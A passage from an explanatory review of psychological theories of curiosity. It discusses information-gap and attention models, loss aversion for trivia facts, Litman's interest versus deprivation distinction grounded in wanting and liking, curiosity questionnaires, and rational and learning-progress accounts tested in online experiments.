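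Surprise could account for some of this increase, and this clue carries two bits of surprise. Golman and colleagues predict that people who have just learned part of an answer will tend to be more curious about the rest, especially if what they learned was surprising. They cite experiments in which people became more curious when researchers gradually revealed a story's main character or the details of a holiday package. However, the model does not specify how much attention a given amount of surprise adds, so it does not predict whether curiosity rises or falls as the gap narrows.

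### Why people open gaps on purpose

Loewenstein suggested in 1994 that people buy crosswords and murder mysteries because they expect the pleasure of satisfying their curiosity to make up for the discomfort of being curious. This fits badly with his observation that the answer tends to disappoint, because people would presumably stop buying mysteries if the answers regularly disappointed them.

The later model is more exact. Before a reader opens the book, they pay no attention to who the murderer is, so the question adds nothing to their utility. While they read, uncertainty lowers their utility by w × H. At the end, the uncertainty is gone and w × V remains. If they like thinking about the solution, they are better off than if they had never wondered. Golman and colleagues draw this conclusion for meaningful questions whose answers are not unpleasant.

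In the simplified formula, though, an answer with a valence of zero leaves readers feeling no better than before they began the book, after some hours of discomfort. The formula can explain a taste for mysteries if people enjoy thinking about the solutions, but not a taste for the suspense itself, which many readers would say is the point of the book.

Golman and colleagues explain why people avoid spoilers by including later actions, such as reading a novel, in the model. A reader who asks a friend not to give away the ending is saving it for when it will have the most effect. Because knowing the ending can make the novel more or less rewarding to read, Golman and colleagues treat that effect as a kind of instrumental value.

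The model also explains why answers disappoint. Learning an answer brings a burst of attention that soon fades. The question then stops being important, because only one answer remains and nothing further depends on it, so attention falls below its earlier level. People who do not foresee this will expect more pleasure from the answer than they get. Uncertainty can also make a pleasure last longer. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, people unexpectedly received a dollar coin with a card. Their good mood lasted longer when the text on the card was hard to understand, although people did not expect uncertainty to have this effect.

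### Keeping attention off bad news

People sometimes refuse useful information, such as the result of a free medical test. Expecting bad news doesn't obviously explain this, because someone who expects bad news already believes that things are probably bad, and on average the news can't be worse than they expect.

Golman and colleagues answer that finding something out makes people think about it more. Suppose an employee expects a poor appraisal. The contents have a valence of −4 whatever the details, and one bit of uncertainty remains. The employee's attention to the question is 0.5 and would rise to 0.8 after reading the appraisal. The gain from satisfying curiosity is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, but the loss from the extra attention is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the employee leaves the appraisal unread.

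If the manager then arranges a meeting about it for the next morning, the employee may be unable to think of anything else. Attention is then already at 1.5, so curiosity is worth 1.5 and outweighs the same drawback of 1.2. Golman and colleagues suggest that this is why people who have avoided a medical test may want a diagnosis once a doctor is asking about their symptoms. The prediction also assumes that the news brings the same amount of extra attention however much the person was already giving the matter.

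This account fits the "ostrich effect", the finding that investors tend to check their portfolios' value when markets are up but not when they are down. Some rival models predict the opposite, on the assumption that people who think well of themselves want to protect that belief and people who think badly of themselves welcome any chance to revise it. The evidence that Golman and colleagues review mostly goes against these models. People are willing to pay more for an assessment of their intelligence or looks when they expect a favourable one.

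Avoiding bad news may make people worse off in the end. Once they have adapted to a definite answer, they can stop thinking about it, but they may keep worrying about an uncertain one for years. If so, people who look further ahead should be more willing to find out. One study found that people who plan their finances over a longer period are more likely to have cancer screening, though they may also look after their health better in other ways.

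### Five tests of the model

Golman and colleagues tested the effects of importance, salience and valence in five online experiments with 2,361 people. Two of the experiments used rebus puzzles, in which a picture stands for a phrase. Participants earned two dollars if they solved three particular puzzles, the last of which was very hard. Those who failed it could click a button to get the solution, but they had to keep clicking without knowing how many clicks it would take. They could give up at any time.

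The first experiment varied importance by changing the order of the puzzles. For some people, the other two bonus puzzles were easy, so the last one usually determined whether they won the money. For the rest, the other two were also hard, so they would usually have missed the bonus anyway. Everyone knew they had lost it before they decided whether to click. The second experiment varied salience by offering the solution either immediately or the next day.

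The other three experiments used a test of how well people recognise emotions in 40 photographs of faces. To learn their exact score, participants had to spend three unpaid minutes on a dull task. In one experiment, the bonus for getting at least half of the answers right was either a dollar or five cents. Everyone would be told whether they had earned it, so they did not need their exact score to find out. In another, participants were emailed the chance to learn their score either within 15 minutes of the test or 24 hours later. In the last, participants took an easy or a hard version of the test and then saw two possible scores, one of which was theirs. Both scores were usually above average after the easy version and below average after the hard one.

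| What varied | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the last puzzle usually decided the bonus | Average clicks, out of 10 | 5.7 if it did, 4.3 if not |
| When people could see the solution | Average clicks, out of 5 | 4.3 at once, 3.2 the next day |
| Size of the bonus | Finished the dull task | 42% for a dollar, 31% for five cents |
| When the email arrived | Started the dull task | 46% within 15 minutes, 37% after a day |
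| Difficulty of the test | Finished the dull task | 59% if easy, 44% if hard |

All five differences are in the predicted direction, but the one for the email is not statistically significant. The email groups differed clearly only in quick responses, with 30% of the early group and 19% of the late group starting the task within an hour of getting the email. People who had just finished a test were probably still at their computers, which could explain their quicker responses without any difference in curiosity. Golman and colleagues reply that busy people in the late group should then have caught up over the following week, which they did not, but those people may have forgotten about the email. The puzzle experiment is better evidence for salience, because the computer asked both groups the question while they were taking part.

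The evidence on importance is stronger, though the puzzle result has another possible explanation. People who had missed the bonus by one puzzle may have clicked more because they wanted to check that they had really been wrong. The experiment with the face test avoids this problem. Its participants also rated how happy they would be with and without the bonus, and how likely they were to get it. Golman and colleagues used these ratings to calculate how widely each person's happiness could vary. This spread was about twice as large with the dollar bonus, and it statistically accounted for the bonus's effect on who did the dull task. But participants gave the ratings after deciding whether to do the task, so the decision may have influenced the ratings.

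In the last experiment, 60% of people who could only get good news finished the task, compared with 54% of those who could get either kind and 39% of those who could only get bad news. The prospect of bad news put many people off, but that 39% still worked for three minutes to find out which of two poor scores was theirs. The model can explain both responses, since curiosity and the wish to avoid bad news have opposite effects. The hard test may also have left people tired or discouraged, and so less willing to do more work.

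### Losing facts

If people judge their knowledge against a reference point, they should mind missing a fact more if they expected to learn it. According to prospect theory, the account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Litovsky, Loewenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Loss aversion, the endowment effect, and gain-loss framing shape preferences*, tested whether people also weigh losses more than gains when the thing at stake is a useless fact, such as which state forbids using other people's Netflix accounts.

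In their first study, 400 people saw six such facts with the key words missing. They could learn three of them for certain, or toss a coin to learn all six or none. Half the participants had first heard that they were on course to learn three, so for them the coin toss meant gaining three more or losing those three. Although the possible outcomes were the same for everyone, only 44% of these participants chose the coin toss, compared with 64% of the others.

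In the second study, 146 people chose between learning three facts and learning four different ones. When people had no prior expectation, 46% chose the three. When they expected to learn those three, 68% chose them.

The third study offered 601 people a choice between learning one of three facts for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of learning all three. Describing the certain option as losing two facts multiplied the odds that people would gamble by about 2.8. Kahneman and Tversky had found the same pattern in choices about human lives.

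These results support the idea of a reference point for knowledge and show that a few words from an experimenter can move it. Because Litovsky and colleagues measured choices, the results do not show that missing the facts felt like deprivation. Attention could also explain part of the effect in the first two studies. In the first study, participants waited five seconds to see which facts would be "theirs", which may have made those facts more salient.

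Attention is a less likely explanation of the third study, in which the researchers showed the lost facts with the missing words blacked out. In a separate check, blacking out the words did not make people more curious or more willing to work to see them.

### Gaps that nobody cares about

Loewenstein's 1994 theory explains curiosity by gaps in knowledge, so it has to explain why people ignore nearly everything they don't know. Hardly anyone minds not knowing how many pebbles are on a beach, for example. The theory counts missing knowledge as a gap only if people want to know it, which excludes the pebbles. But with this definition, the theory comes close to saying that people are curious about the things they want to know.

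In the later model, people ignore the pebbles because the question gets no attention. The attention weight explains somewhat more than the earlier reply did, because curiosity is not the only evidence of attention. Golman and colleagues specify in advance what should raise attention, and they can change the size of a bonus or the length of a delay without knowing how curious anyone is. When they did so, people's willingness to work for the answer mostly changed as predicted.

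Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein also apply the same weight to gambling in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*. They assume that betting on an event makes people think about it more, so they predict that people will tend to avoid a gamble when the uncertainty is unpleasant to think about and may seek one out when it is pleasant. Because the weight helps predict gambling, it is more than another name for curiosity.

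But none of the five experiments measured attention directly. Golman and colleagues cite a finding by Kang and colleagues that links curiosity to wider pupils, a sign of attention. Wider pupils are also a sign of arousal, though, and a person may well pay attention to a question because they are already curious about it.

The model is least able to explain differences in curiosity about questions that people have already noticed. In the trivia experiments, every participant read each question on a screen, so all the questions were about equally salient. Few of the answers could have made anyone happier or sadder, so none of the questions was very important in the model's sense, and nothing surprising had happened yet. Participants were still far more curious about some questions than others. Uncertainty may account for part of the difference. To explain the rest with the model, researchers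 would have to assume that some questions received more attention than others and infer how much more from the curiosity ratings themselves.

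## Litman's theory: interest, deprivation, wanting and liking

Wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson of the University of Michigan reached this conclusion by studying how rats respond to food. Jordan Litman later used it to explain why one question can be mildly pleasant to wonder about while another is bothersome until it is answered. In Loewenstein's theory, both would be cases of deprivation.

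### Wanting and liking in animals

Animals need dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, to pursue rewards, but they seem to enjoy them even when most of it is gone. Many researchers in the 1980s thought that because dopamine was necessary for pursuit, it was also the source of pleasure. Berridge and Robinson tested this by destroying nearly all the dopamine fibres in rats' forebrains. The rats did nothing to get food and would have starved without tube feeding. But when sugar water trickled into their mouths, they licked their lips as healthy rats do, and they gaped at bitter liquids as usual.

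Extra dopamine has the opposite effect. Mice with a genetic change that leaves more dopamine between their brain cells hurry towards a sweet reward and are harder to distract on the way. But when they taste it, they lick their lips no more than other mice do.

Opioids, the brain's own relatives of morphine, do affect these signs of enjoyment. When researchers inject a tiny amount of an opioid drug into certain spots in the nucleus accumbens or the ventral pallidum, two regions deep in the brain, rats lick their lips more at the taste of sugar. Elsewhere in the accumbens, the same drug makes them eat more without any sign that they enjoy the food more. So it is only roughly true that dopamine produces wanting and opioids produce liking. According to *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* (2021), wanting also involves more brain areas and chemical messengers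 than liking does, and those involved in wanting are easier to activate. If so, a reward could easily arouse strong wanting and little liking.

Nobody knows what the rats feel, and in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to show that they refer to processes researchers can detect from outside, whether or not the animal is conscious of them.

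### Wanting and reasoned desire

Berridge calls this kind of wanting incentive salience. It makes a reward, or a sign of one, hard to ignore and draws a person towards it. Ordinary desire depends more on judgement. Someone may book a dental check-up because they want healthy teeth, even though the dentist's chair doesn't attract them. After a large lunch, the same person may feel drawn to a bakery they have no wish to enter, because they have learned to associate its smell with food. *Social 'wanting' dysfunction in autism* gives the similar example of a picture of a chocolate bar.

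Wanting and liking usually go together. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the main exception, because people can intensely want a drug long after they have stopped enjoying it.

How much people want a reward can also change without their noticing. Berridge describes an experiment in which happy, angry or neutral faces appeared on a screen too briefly to be consciously seen. Thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after neutral ones, and were willing to pay more for it. Angry faces made them pour, drink and offer less. People who were not thirsty showed none of these effects, and neither kind of face changed how people rated their mood.

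### Interest and deprivation

Information can be a reward too, so people might want it and like it to different degrees. Before Litman developed this idea, he and Jimerson had divided curiosity into a pleasant feeling of interest and a feeling of deprivation. In *The Measurement of Curiosity As a Feeling of Deprivation* (Litman and Jimerson, 2004), they set out to measure the second kind, the uncertainty and tension that make people look for an answer.

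Litman's handbook chapter *Curiosity* (2019) describes interest as a relaxed "take it or leave it" attitude, in which people hope to have fun learning something. Deprivation is an uncomfortable "need to know" that grows until people get the particular fact they are missing. A visitor to an aquarium might read the sign about octopuses out of interest. If the octopus then reminds them of a film whose title they can't remember, they may feel deprived until they recall it.

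*Piquing Curiosity* adds that people feel deprived of information when it seems substantial and meaningful, and when having it might make them feel more competent. Failing to remember a film title, for example, can make a person feel incompetent even though the title is hardly substantial information.

Litman's distinction resembles Berlyne's between diversive and specific exploration, but it is based mainly on how curiosity feels, whereas Berlyne's is based on what people are looking for. For example, someone idly wondering how many hearts an octopus has wants one specific fact, but feels interest rather than deprivation.

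Litman's distinction between two kinds of curiosity helps explain why people both seek curiosity out and try to end it, which the older theories did not explain well. On his account, people seek out interest because they expect to enjoy learning, and they try to end deprivation because it is uncomfortable. A reader might open a detective story out of interest and stay up to finish it out of deprivation. Litman also predicts that deprivation makes people more intensely curious than interest does, and more persistent in looking for the answer.

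### The scheme of 2005

Litman (2005), in *Curiosity and the pleasures of learning*, combined interest and deprivation with wanting and liking. Each kind of curiosity corresponds to a level of wanting and a level of liking. The scheme has four cells, and Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, sets them out as follows.

| | Low wanting | High wanting |
|---|---|---|
| **High liking** | Curiosity as interest (aesthetic appreciation) | Curiosity as deprivation (perceptual or conceptual fluency) |
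| **Low liking** | Ambivalent disinterest or boredom (spontaneous alternation, novelty seeking) | Need to clear up uncertainty (need for cognitive closure, morbid or lurid curiosity) |

The phrases in brackets link each cell to something psychologists had studied separately. A person who stops to admire a painting enjoys it without having craved it. Fluency is how easily people perceive or understand something, as when a blurred shape suddenly becomes a face. Spontaneous alternation is the tendency of rats to turn left in a maze if they turned right last time, even when neither side offers anything special. The need for cognitive closure is the wish for a definite answer, almost regardless of what the answer is. A driver who slows down to look at a crash and then wishes they hadn't is showing morbid curiosity.

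In Litman's scheme, interest and deprivation both involve high liking and differ only in wanting. Strong wanting with little liking is a separate category. Popular summaries tend to match interest with liking and deprivation with wanting. For example, WAMC's *Is Curiosity a Positive or Negative Feeling* (2017) explains the two kinds of curiosity as a changing balance of wanting against liking, which suggests that one rises as the other falls.

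The mistake is easy to make because deprivation is unpleasant, but liking here means the pleasure people get from the answer. Thirst is unpleasant too, and it makes water more enjoyable. *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience* instead describes liking as the pleasure a person expects, whereas *Social 'wanting' dysfunction in autism* connects it with consuming the reward. If liking meant expected pleasure, it would be almost the same as interest, which Litman defines by the pleasure people expect from learning.

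The combination of high wanting and low liking can help explain why answers so often disappoint. People may want gossip, for example, more than they like it. Loewenstein had to explain such cases by supposing that people misjudge how much they will enjoy the answer. Litman's scheme does not require this mistake, since a person can want information without expecting to enjoy it.

However, the scheme does not specify where a given question will fall. Someone who badly wants to hear a piece of gossip may be in either of the cells on the right, and researchers can tell which one only when the person hears it and is delighted or let down. To predict people's curiosity with the theory, researchers need a sign they can observe before the answer arrives.

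### Unknown answers and answers on the tip of the tongue

In *Epistemic curiosity, feeling-of-knowing, and exploratory behaviour* (2005), Litman, Hutchins and Russon looked for such a sign in people's sense of how close they are to knowing an answer. They gave 265 university students 12 general-knowledge questions. For each one, the students said whether they knew the answer, had it on the tip of their tongue, or did not know it. They then rated how curious they were to see the answer, and could look at as many of the answers as they liked. The students also filled in two questionnaires, one about how much they generally enjoy learning new things and one about how often they feel deprived of information.

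| Report | Size of the gap | Curiosity and looking | Trait linked to curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the tip of the tongue | Smallest | Most | Deprivation |
| Don't know | Largest | Less | Interest |
| Know | None | Least | |

The students were most curious about answers they had almost remembered, and they looked at more of those answers. This supports Loewenstein's prediction that curiosity grows as a gap narrows. Janet Metcalfe and colleagues later studied this tip-of-the-tongue state in more detail. The experiment also found that students who scored high on deprivation were especially curious about answers on the tip of their tongue, while those who scored high on interest were especially curious about answers they did not know.

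This pattern is the best evidence that Litman's distinction applies to episodes of curiosity as well as to personalities. It may also help explain why some trivia questions arouse more curiosity than equally salient ones. Two students could read the same question with the same attention but be in different states of curiosity, because one half remembers the answer and the other has never heard it.

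But the evidence that a tip-of-the-tongue state feels tense is indirect. It comes from a questionnaire about how the students generally feel, and they might have described their feelings about a particular question differently. The students also sorted the questions themselves. A football fan is more likely to have a footballer's name on the tip of their tongue, and more likely to care about it, so some of the extra curiosity may have come from interest in the topic and not from almost remembering the answer.

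### What the questionnaires ask

Litman and Jimerson built their deprivation questionnaire by giving 27 statements to 321 people and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike. They found three groups and made a five-item scale from each. The scales cover a need to feel competent, intolerance of missing or inadequate information, and an urgent need to solve problems.

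Researchers now often use a shorter questionnaire that Litman published in 2008, with five statements for interest and five for deprivation. *Inquisitive but not discerning* (Zedelius, Gross and Schooler, 2022) quotes an example of each. The interest statement is "I find it fascinating to learn new information". The deprivation statement describes spending hours on a single problem because "I just can't rest without knowing the answer". People respond on a four-point scale from "almost never" to "almost always".

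Factor analysis generally supports the division. When 355 students filled in six curiosity questionnaires, the deprivation scales formed one factor and the others mostly formed another, though part of an older questionnaire about epistemic curiosity overlapped with deprivation. According to Zedelius and colleagues, the two traits usually correlate at about 0.40 to 0.50, so either score accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the other. *Academic engagement mediates the association between curiosity and mathematics achievement* (Du, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 among 677 Chinese schoolchildren. Du's questionnaire statements were all about mathematics, and perhaps a child can hate leaving a sum unfinished without enjoying the subject.

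It is less clear whether people high in deprivation are also more anxious. In 2004, Litman and Jimerson found minimal correlations between their scales and anxiety, anger and depression, and took this as evidence that the scales measure something other than general unhappiness. Zedelius and colleagues cite that article, along with a later one, for the claim that people high in deprivation are more anxious, angry and depressed. In a later sample of 372 people, deprivation did correlate positively with negative traits like these. There may well be a link, but the 2004 article is poor evidence for it.

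Later questionnaires have added more dimensions. In 2018, Todd Kashdan and colleagues published the Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale, which includes "joyous exploration" and "deprivation sensitivity" alongside social curiosity, thrill seeking and the ability to tolerate the stress of new situations. CIC, an American association of colleges, reproduces some of its statements, including "Thinking about solutions to difficult conceptual problems can keep me awake at night" for deprivation sensitivity. The statement about finding new information fascinating, listed under joyous exploration, also appears word for word in Litman's interest scale. Agreement between questionnaires that share statements is weak evidence that both measure something real.

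Other researchers divide curiosity without referring to feelings. In a theory by the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki, diversive curiosity leads people to seek more information when they have too little to think about, and specific curiosity leads them to resolve inconsistencies. Specific curiosity need not be unpleasant. In *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*, Nishikawa, Kanai and colleagues (2026) tested an English version of a questionnaire based on this theory with 687 students at the University of Sussex and found the two expected factors. In the Japanese version, people high in diversive curiosity tended to seek fun (a correlation of 0.52), and people high in specific curiosity tended to prefer order (0.31).

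Hatano and Inagaki's two kinds of curiosity seem much like Litman's, except that they are not defined by feelings. If questionnaires based on either theory produce two factors, finding two factors cannot show which theory describes those factors correctly. The factors may reflect differences in how much people enjoy learning and how uncomfortable they find uncertainty, or only differences in how widely people explore and how long they stick with one problem.

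### What the traits predict

If interest and deprivation are different traits, they should be linked to different behaviour. Zedelius and colleagues found such a difference in four online studies of American adults. In the first, 543 people rated how familiar they were with 72 terms from history, geography, religion and politics, a third of which were invented for this or earlier research. People high in deprivation were more likely to say that they knew the invented terms. They also tended to mistake new statements for ones they had already read. In later studies, people high in deprivation found more meaning in impressive-sounding nonsense and were more likely to believe false news stories.

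People high in interest had better general knowledge, were better at telling good information from bad, and were more willing to admit that they might be wrong. Zedelius and colleagues had not planned to compare interest and deprivation in the first study, but they predicted the difference for the other three and found it again.

They suggest that people high in deprivation are open to any information, whatever its quality. The later studies tested whether boasting or a lack of analytical thinking explained the results, and neither seems to. But cause and effect could run the other way. People who are easily confused about what they know may often feel that an answer is just out of reach, and so score high on deprivation.

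In school mathematics, interest is slightly more closely linked to marks than deprivation is. Du compared the schoolchildren's curiosity with their marks in an end-of-term examination and found a correlation of 0.38 for interest and 0.27 for deprivation. Both kinds of curiosity went with working harder and enjoying lessons more, which in turn went with better marks. After Du accounted for effort and enjoyment, interest was still weakly linked to marks, while deprivation was linked to them mainly through the children's engagement with their lessons.

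In Du's survey, effort and participation correlated slightly more with interest (0.40) than with deprivation (0.36), although Du had expected deprivation to be more closely tied to sustained effort. This result doesn't support Litman's prediction that deprived people are more persistent, but it doesn't refute it either, because he was writing about single episodes of curiosity. A child who can't leave one problem alone may still do little homework over a term. Because Du surveyed the children only once, the data also can't rule out that good marks made some of them more interested.

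Interest is not always the more desirable trait. In *The Impact of Epistemic Curiosity on Traffic Risky Behavior*, people high in interest reported more risky behaviour in traffic, but people high in deprivation did not. Perhaps some people who enjoy discovering new things also enjoy taking risks to see what happens.

### Two traits or two brain systems?

None of this evidence shows that interest and deprivation depend on different combinations of brain systems. Factor analysis sorts people's answers, and answers can form separate groups even if a single system produces them. A questionnaire about meals might separate people who love breakfast from people who love dinner, but that wouldn't show that the brain has separate appetites for morning and evening.

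The questionnaires also do not measure wanting and liking, the two dimensions of Litman's scheme. They score people on interest and deprivation, which are two of the scheme's four cells. To test the scheme, researchers would need to measure how strongly a question attracts people before they see the answer and how much they enjoy the answer afterwards. Interested and deprived people should differ in the first measurement and be about equal in the second. Researchers would also need to know which kind of curiosity someone is feeling at the time. Rice developed a questionnaire for this purpose in *Development and Initial Validation of an Inventory of State Epistemic Curiosity*, because most earlier research had treated interest and deprivation as traits.

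Even good ratings might miss incentive salience. Berridge argues that people have poor access to some of their own motives and often construct a plausible explanation when asked for one. In the experiment with the hidden faces, the drink became more or less attractive while people's ratings of their mood stayed the same. Answers to a curiosity questionnaire are even further from the brain processes that Berridge studies, because people have to remember many past episodes and summarise how they felt. Questionnaires for young children are more indirect still, because parents fill them in. CCAM's *Epistemic Curiosity in Young Children (I/D-YC)* asks how often a child appears to show signs of each type.

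Deprivation and incentive salience may also be different sorts of thing. Incentive salience makes a reward attractive, but doesn't necessarily cause discomfort. Deprivation is an uncomfortable feeling that goes away when a person gets the answer, so it resembles a drive. According to Berridge, motivation researchers have largely replaced drives with incentives. Strong wanting could explain why someone can't stop thinking about a question, but not why they feel uncomfortable, so Litman's theory needs another source for the discomfort.

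Drugs could provide a more direct test. If the scheme is right and the findings from rats apply to information, people given a drug that weakens dopamine's effects should be less desperate for an answer on the tip of their tongue but enjoy it just as much when it comes. Their curiosity would become more like interest. A drug that blocks opioids should make the answer less enjoyable in both kinds of curiosity.

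Wanting and liking might also be stages of every episode of curiosity instead of a way to distinguish two kinds. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) treats curiosity as a single emotion. It begins when people judge that a gap in their knowledge is new, relevant and worth filling, and that they are able to fill it. They then want the knowledge as a reward, and they may like it when they get it. This could explain why the students in 2005 were most curious about answers on the tip of their tongue, since people feel most able to fill those gaps. It would not by itself explain why deprivation was associated with curiosity about tip-of-the-tongue answers and interest with curiosity about unknown ones.

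## Curiosity as a way of choosing what to learn

Nobody has time to learn everything, so learners have to choose. Some psychologists think the purpose of curiosity is to help with this choice, by drawing people towards whatever is most worth learning next. These psychologists work out what a sensible learner would want to know, and then check whether people are curious about the same things.

### The value of knowledge

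Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, imagine a learner who will meet various things in the future and has to respond correctly to each. Every item has a need probability p, which is the chance that it will come up next. The learner also has a confidence c for each item, which is the chance of responding correctly. The value of everything the learner knows is

V = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

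or the chance of getting the next item right. Suppose a receptionist has to greet three visitors by name. One makes half of all the visits, and the receptionist is 90% sure of that name. The other two make a quarter of the visits each, and the receptionist is only 20% sure of theirs. V is then 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55. Becoming certain of the frequent visitor's name would add 0.05 to this, while becoming certain of one of the others would add 0.20.

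Dubey and Griffiths assume that confidence grows with exposure, quickly at first and then more slowly:

c = 1 − e^(−h)

where h is the number of times the learner has met the item. One meeting takes confidence from zero to 63%, a second takes it to 86% and a third to 95%. The slope of this curve is e^(−h), which equals 1 − c, so a little more exposure to an item raises V at the rate p × (1 − c). Dubey and Griffiths define curiosity about an item as this rate.

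### New items and half-learned items

Which topics a learner should be most curious about depends on whether past exposure predicts future need. Past exposure doesn't predict need in an exam that draws questions at random from the whole syllabus, because every topic has the same p. Curiosity is then proportional to 1 − c and is strongest for topics the student has never encountered.

In much of everyday life, people are more likely to need what they have often met before. The visitors whom a receptionist has seen most often are the likeliest to come again. Dubey and Griffiths represent this by making p proportional to h. Rearranging the equation for confidence gives h = −ln(1 − c), so

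curiosity ∝ −(1 − c) ln(1 − c)

The derivation assumes that need causes exposure. Studying a visitor's photograph does not make the visitor come more often, so p stays the same while the learner works out the value of another look.

| Confidence (c) | Room to improve (1 − c) | Past exposure, −ln(1 − c) | Curiosity if need grows with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.09 |
| 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
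| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.15 |

The second column also shows curiosity when need is the same for every item, and it falls steadily as confidence rises. In the last column, curiosity peaks at a confidence of about 63%. Below that, the learner has plenty to learn about the item but little reason to expect to meet it again. At 95%, the learner will probably need the item but already knows it well.

Dubey and Griffiths add that these predictions hold for any learning curve that keeps rising. That seems too strong, because the preference for new items depends on learning being fastest at the start. Someone who takes up Hungarian may learn less in the first lesson than in the tenth, when they know enough to follow the teacher. With a curve like that, a completely new subject would not offer the largest gain even if every subject were equally likely to be useful.

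### A quiz with two sets of rules

Dubey and Griffiths tested the model by changing which answers people were likely to need. They recruited 298 people online, who rated their curiosity and confidence about 40 of the trivia questions from Kang and colleagues' study. Participants then went through the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Afterwards they took a quiz on ten of the questions and earned eight cents for each correct answer. One group knew that the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, while the other knew that every question was equally likely to come up.

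The first group mostly revealed answers they were moderately confident about, and the second group revealed more answers when they were less confident. The model predicts both patterns. These results exclude 78 people, about a quarter of the sample, who revealed almost none or almost all of the answers.

However, the answers were worth money, which made them instrumental information, so people could have behaved this way without being curious at all. If a participant's confidence is c, revealing the answer raises their chance of getting it right by 1 − c. If the question's chance of appearing in the quiz is proportional to c, the expected gain is proportional to c × (1 − c), which is highest at 50%. If every question is equally likely to appear, the gain is highest when confidence is zero. A participant who cared only about the eight cents would therefore produce the same two patterns. The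 curiosity ratings don't help distinguish the two explanations, because participants gave them before they learned how the quiz would work. The experiment shows that people prepare sensibly for a quiz, but not that their curiosity changes with what they expect to need.

### The learning-progress hypothesis

A student dividing an evening between several subjects faces much the same problem. In a 2025 review, Ten and colleagues argue that theories of this kind share the aim of maximising knowledge. They say that Son and Sethi had already written down an equivalent formula for such a student. But to find the best timetable, the student would need to know in advance how quickly more work on each subject would improve their knowledge, and students do not know this.

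Frédéric Kaplan, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Jacqueline Gottlieb have proposed a simpler rule, which robot designers also use. Learners track how fast they have recently been improving at each activity, a rate called learning progress, and find improvement rewarding. They stay with an activity while they are getting better at it and move on when they stop improving.

Learning progress is different from difficulty. Suppose a guitarist is practising two pieces and plays about half of each correctly, but one has been improving all week and the other has not changed for a month. A guitarist who looked for a moderate challenge would be equally drawn to both, while one who followed learning progress would choose the piece that is improving.

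The rule also keeps people away from things that nobody can learn. Someone trying to predict coin tosses will be wrong half the time, so the task looks challenging, but their predictions will never get better.

### Four families of monsters

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose what to practise and recorded how well they were doing. The 382 participants saw cartoon monsters from four families, guessed which of two foods each monster liked, and found out at once whether they were right.

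| Family | What decided the food |
|---|---|
| Easiest | The only feature that varied, such as the size of a flame |
| Fairly easy | One of two features that varied |
| Hard | A combination of two features |
| Random | Nothing, so nobody could learn it |

Everyone practised each family 15 times and then made 250 more guesses, choosing a family each time. Ten and colleagues asked 196 people to learn as much as they could about all four families and told them to expect a test. The other 186 could choose however they liked. Everyone received a dollar regardless of performance.

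People who expected a test spent 37% of their guesses on the random family. The others preferred the easiest family and spent 33% of their guesses on it. Even so, 52 of the 186 people who did not expect a test mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who did. Mastery meant getting 13 out of 15 guesses right.

Ten and colleagues then tried to predict each person's choices. They gave every family a score

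score = a × success + b × progress

and assumed that people were more likely to choose families with higher scores. Success was the proportion of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts at that family. Progress was the difference between the success rates in the first ten and the last nine of those attempts, which overlap by four. The weights a and b could differ from person to person. For more than 70% of participants, this model predicted choices better than models that used success alone, progress alone or neither, even after a penalty for its extra weight.

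This is good evidence that changes in performance affected people's choices, but it does not show that most people sought progress. On a rescaled range of −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 among people who expected a test and 0.08 among the rest, and it varied widely. Many participants must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave a family when their performance on it was changing. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration*, a later study of differences between explorers, notes that group averages can obscure what drives individuals.

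People who followed progress learned more. Among participants who chose mainly by how much progress they were making, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to families they often got wrong. The second group spent more of their time on the random family. But people who are good at spotting rules will also make more progress on the hard family, so ability could explain both their choices and their results.

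### Hide and seek

In the monster game, people had to keep guessing for 250 rounds. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, used a game that gave players more freedom. It had three cartoon characters. A character hid behind a long hedge, and the player clicked where they thought it would reappear. One character's hiding places were widely scattered but rarely shifted to a new part of the hedge. Another stayed close to one spot but often moved to a new one, and the third was in between. Players could switch characters whenever they liked, and good guesses earned no prize.

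Poli and colleagues used a mathematical model of learning to estimate how much each player's errors had shrunk from one guess to the next, and how much the player could expect errors to shrink with each of the other characters. Among the 55 adults they analysed, a one-standard-deviation increase in progress with the current character reduced the odds of switching by about 12%. When players did switch, they tended to choose the character with more expected progress, but novelty mattered more. A one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.39, compared with 1.27 for expected progress. The effect of novelty faded as the game went on.

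An earlier experiment found no such effect of progress. As Poli and colleagues describe it, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb offered adults 64 games and asked how much they had improved at each. The answers were unrelated to which games people chose next. Players tended to move from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they had not tried. Poli and colleagues suggest that people are poor at reporting their own progress, and that their choices may depend on estimates they are not aware of making. If so, people could still be following progress, but researchers would have to calculate each person's progress instead of asking about it.

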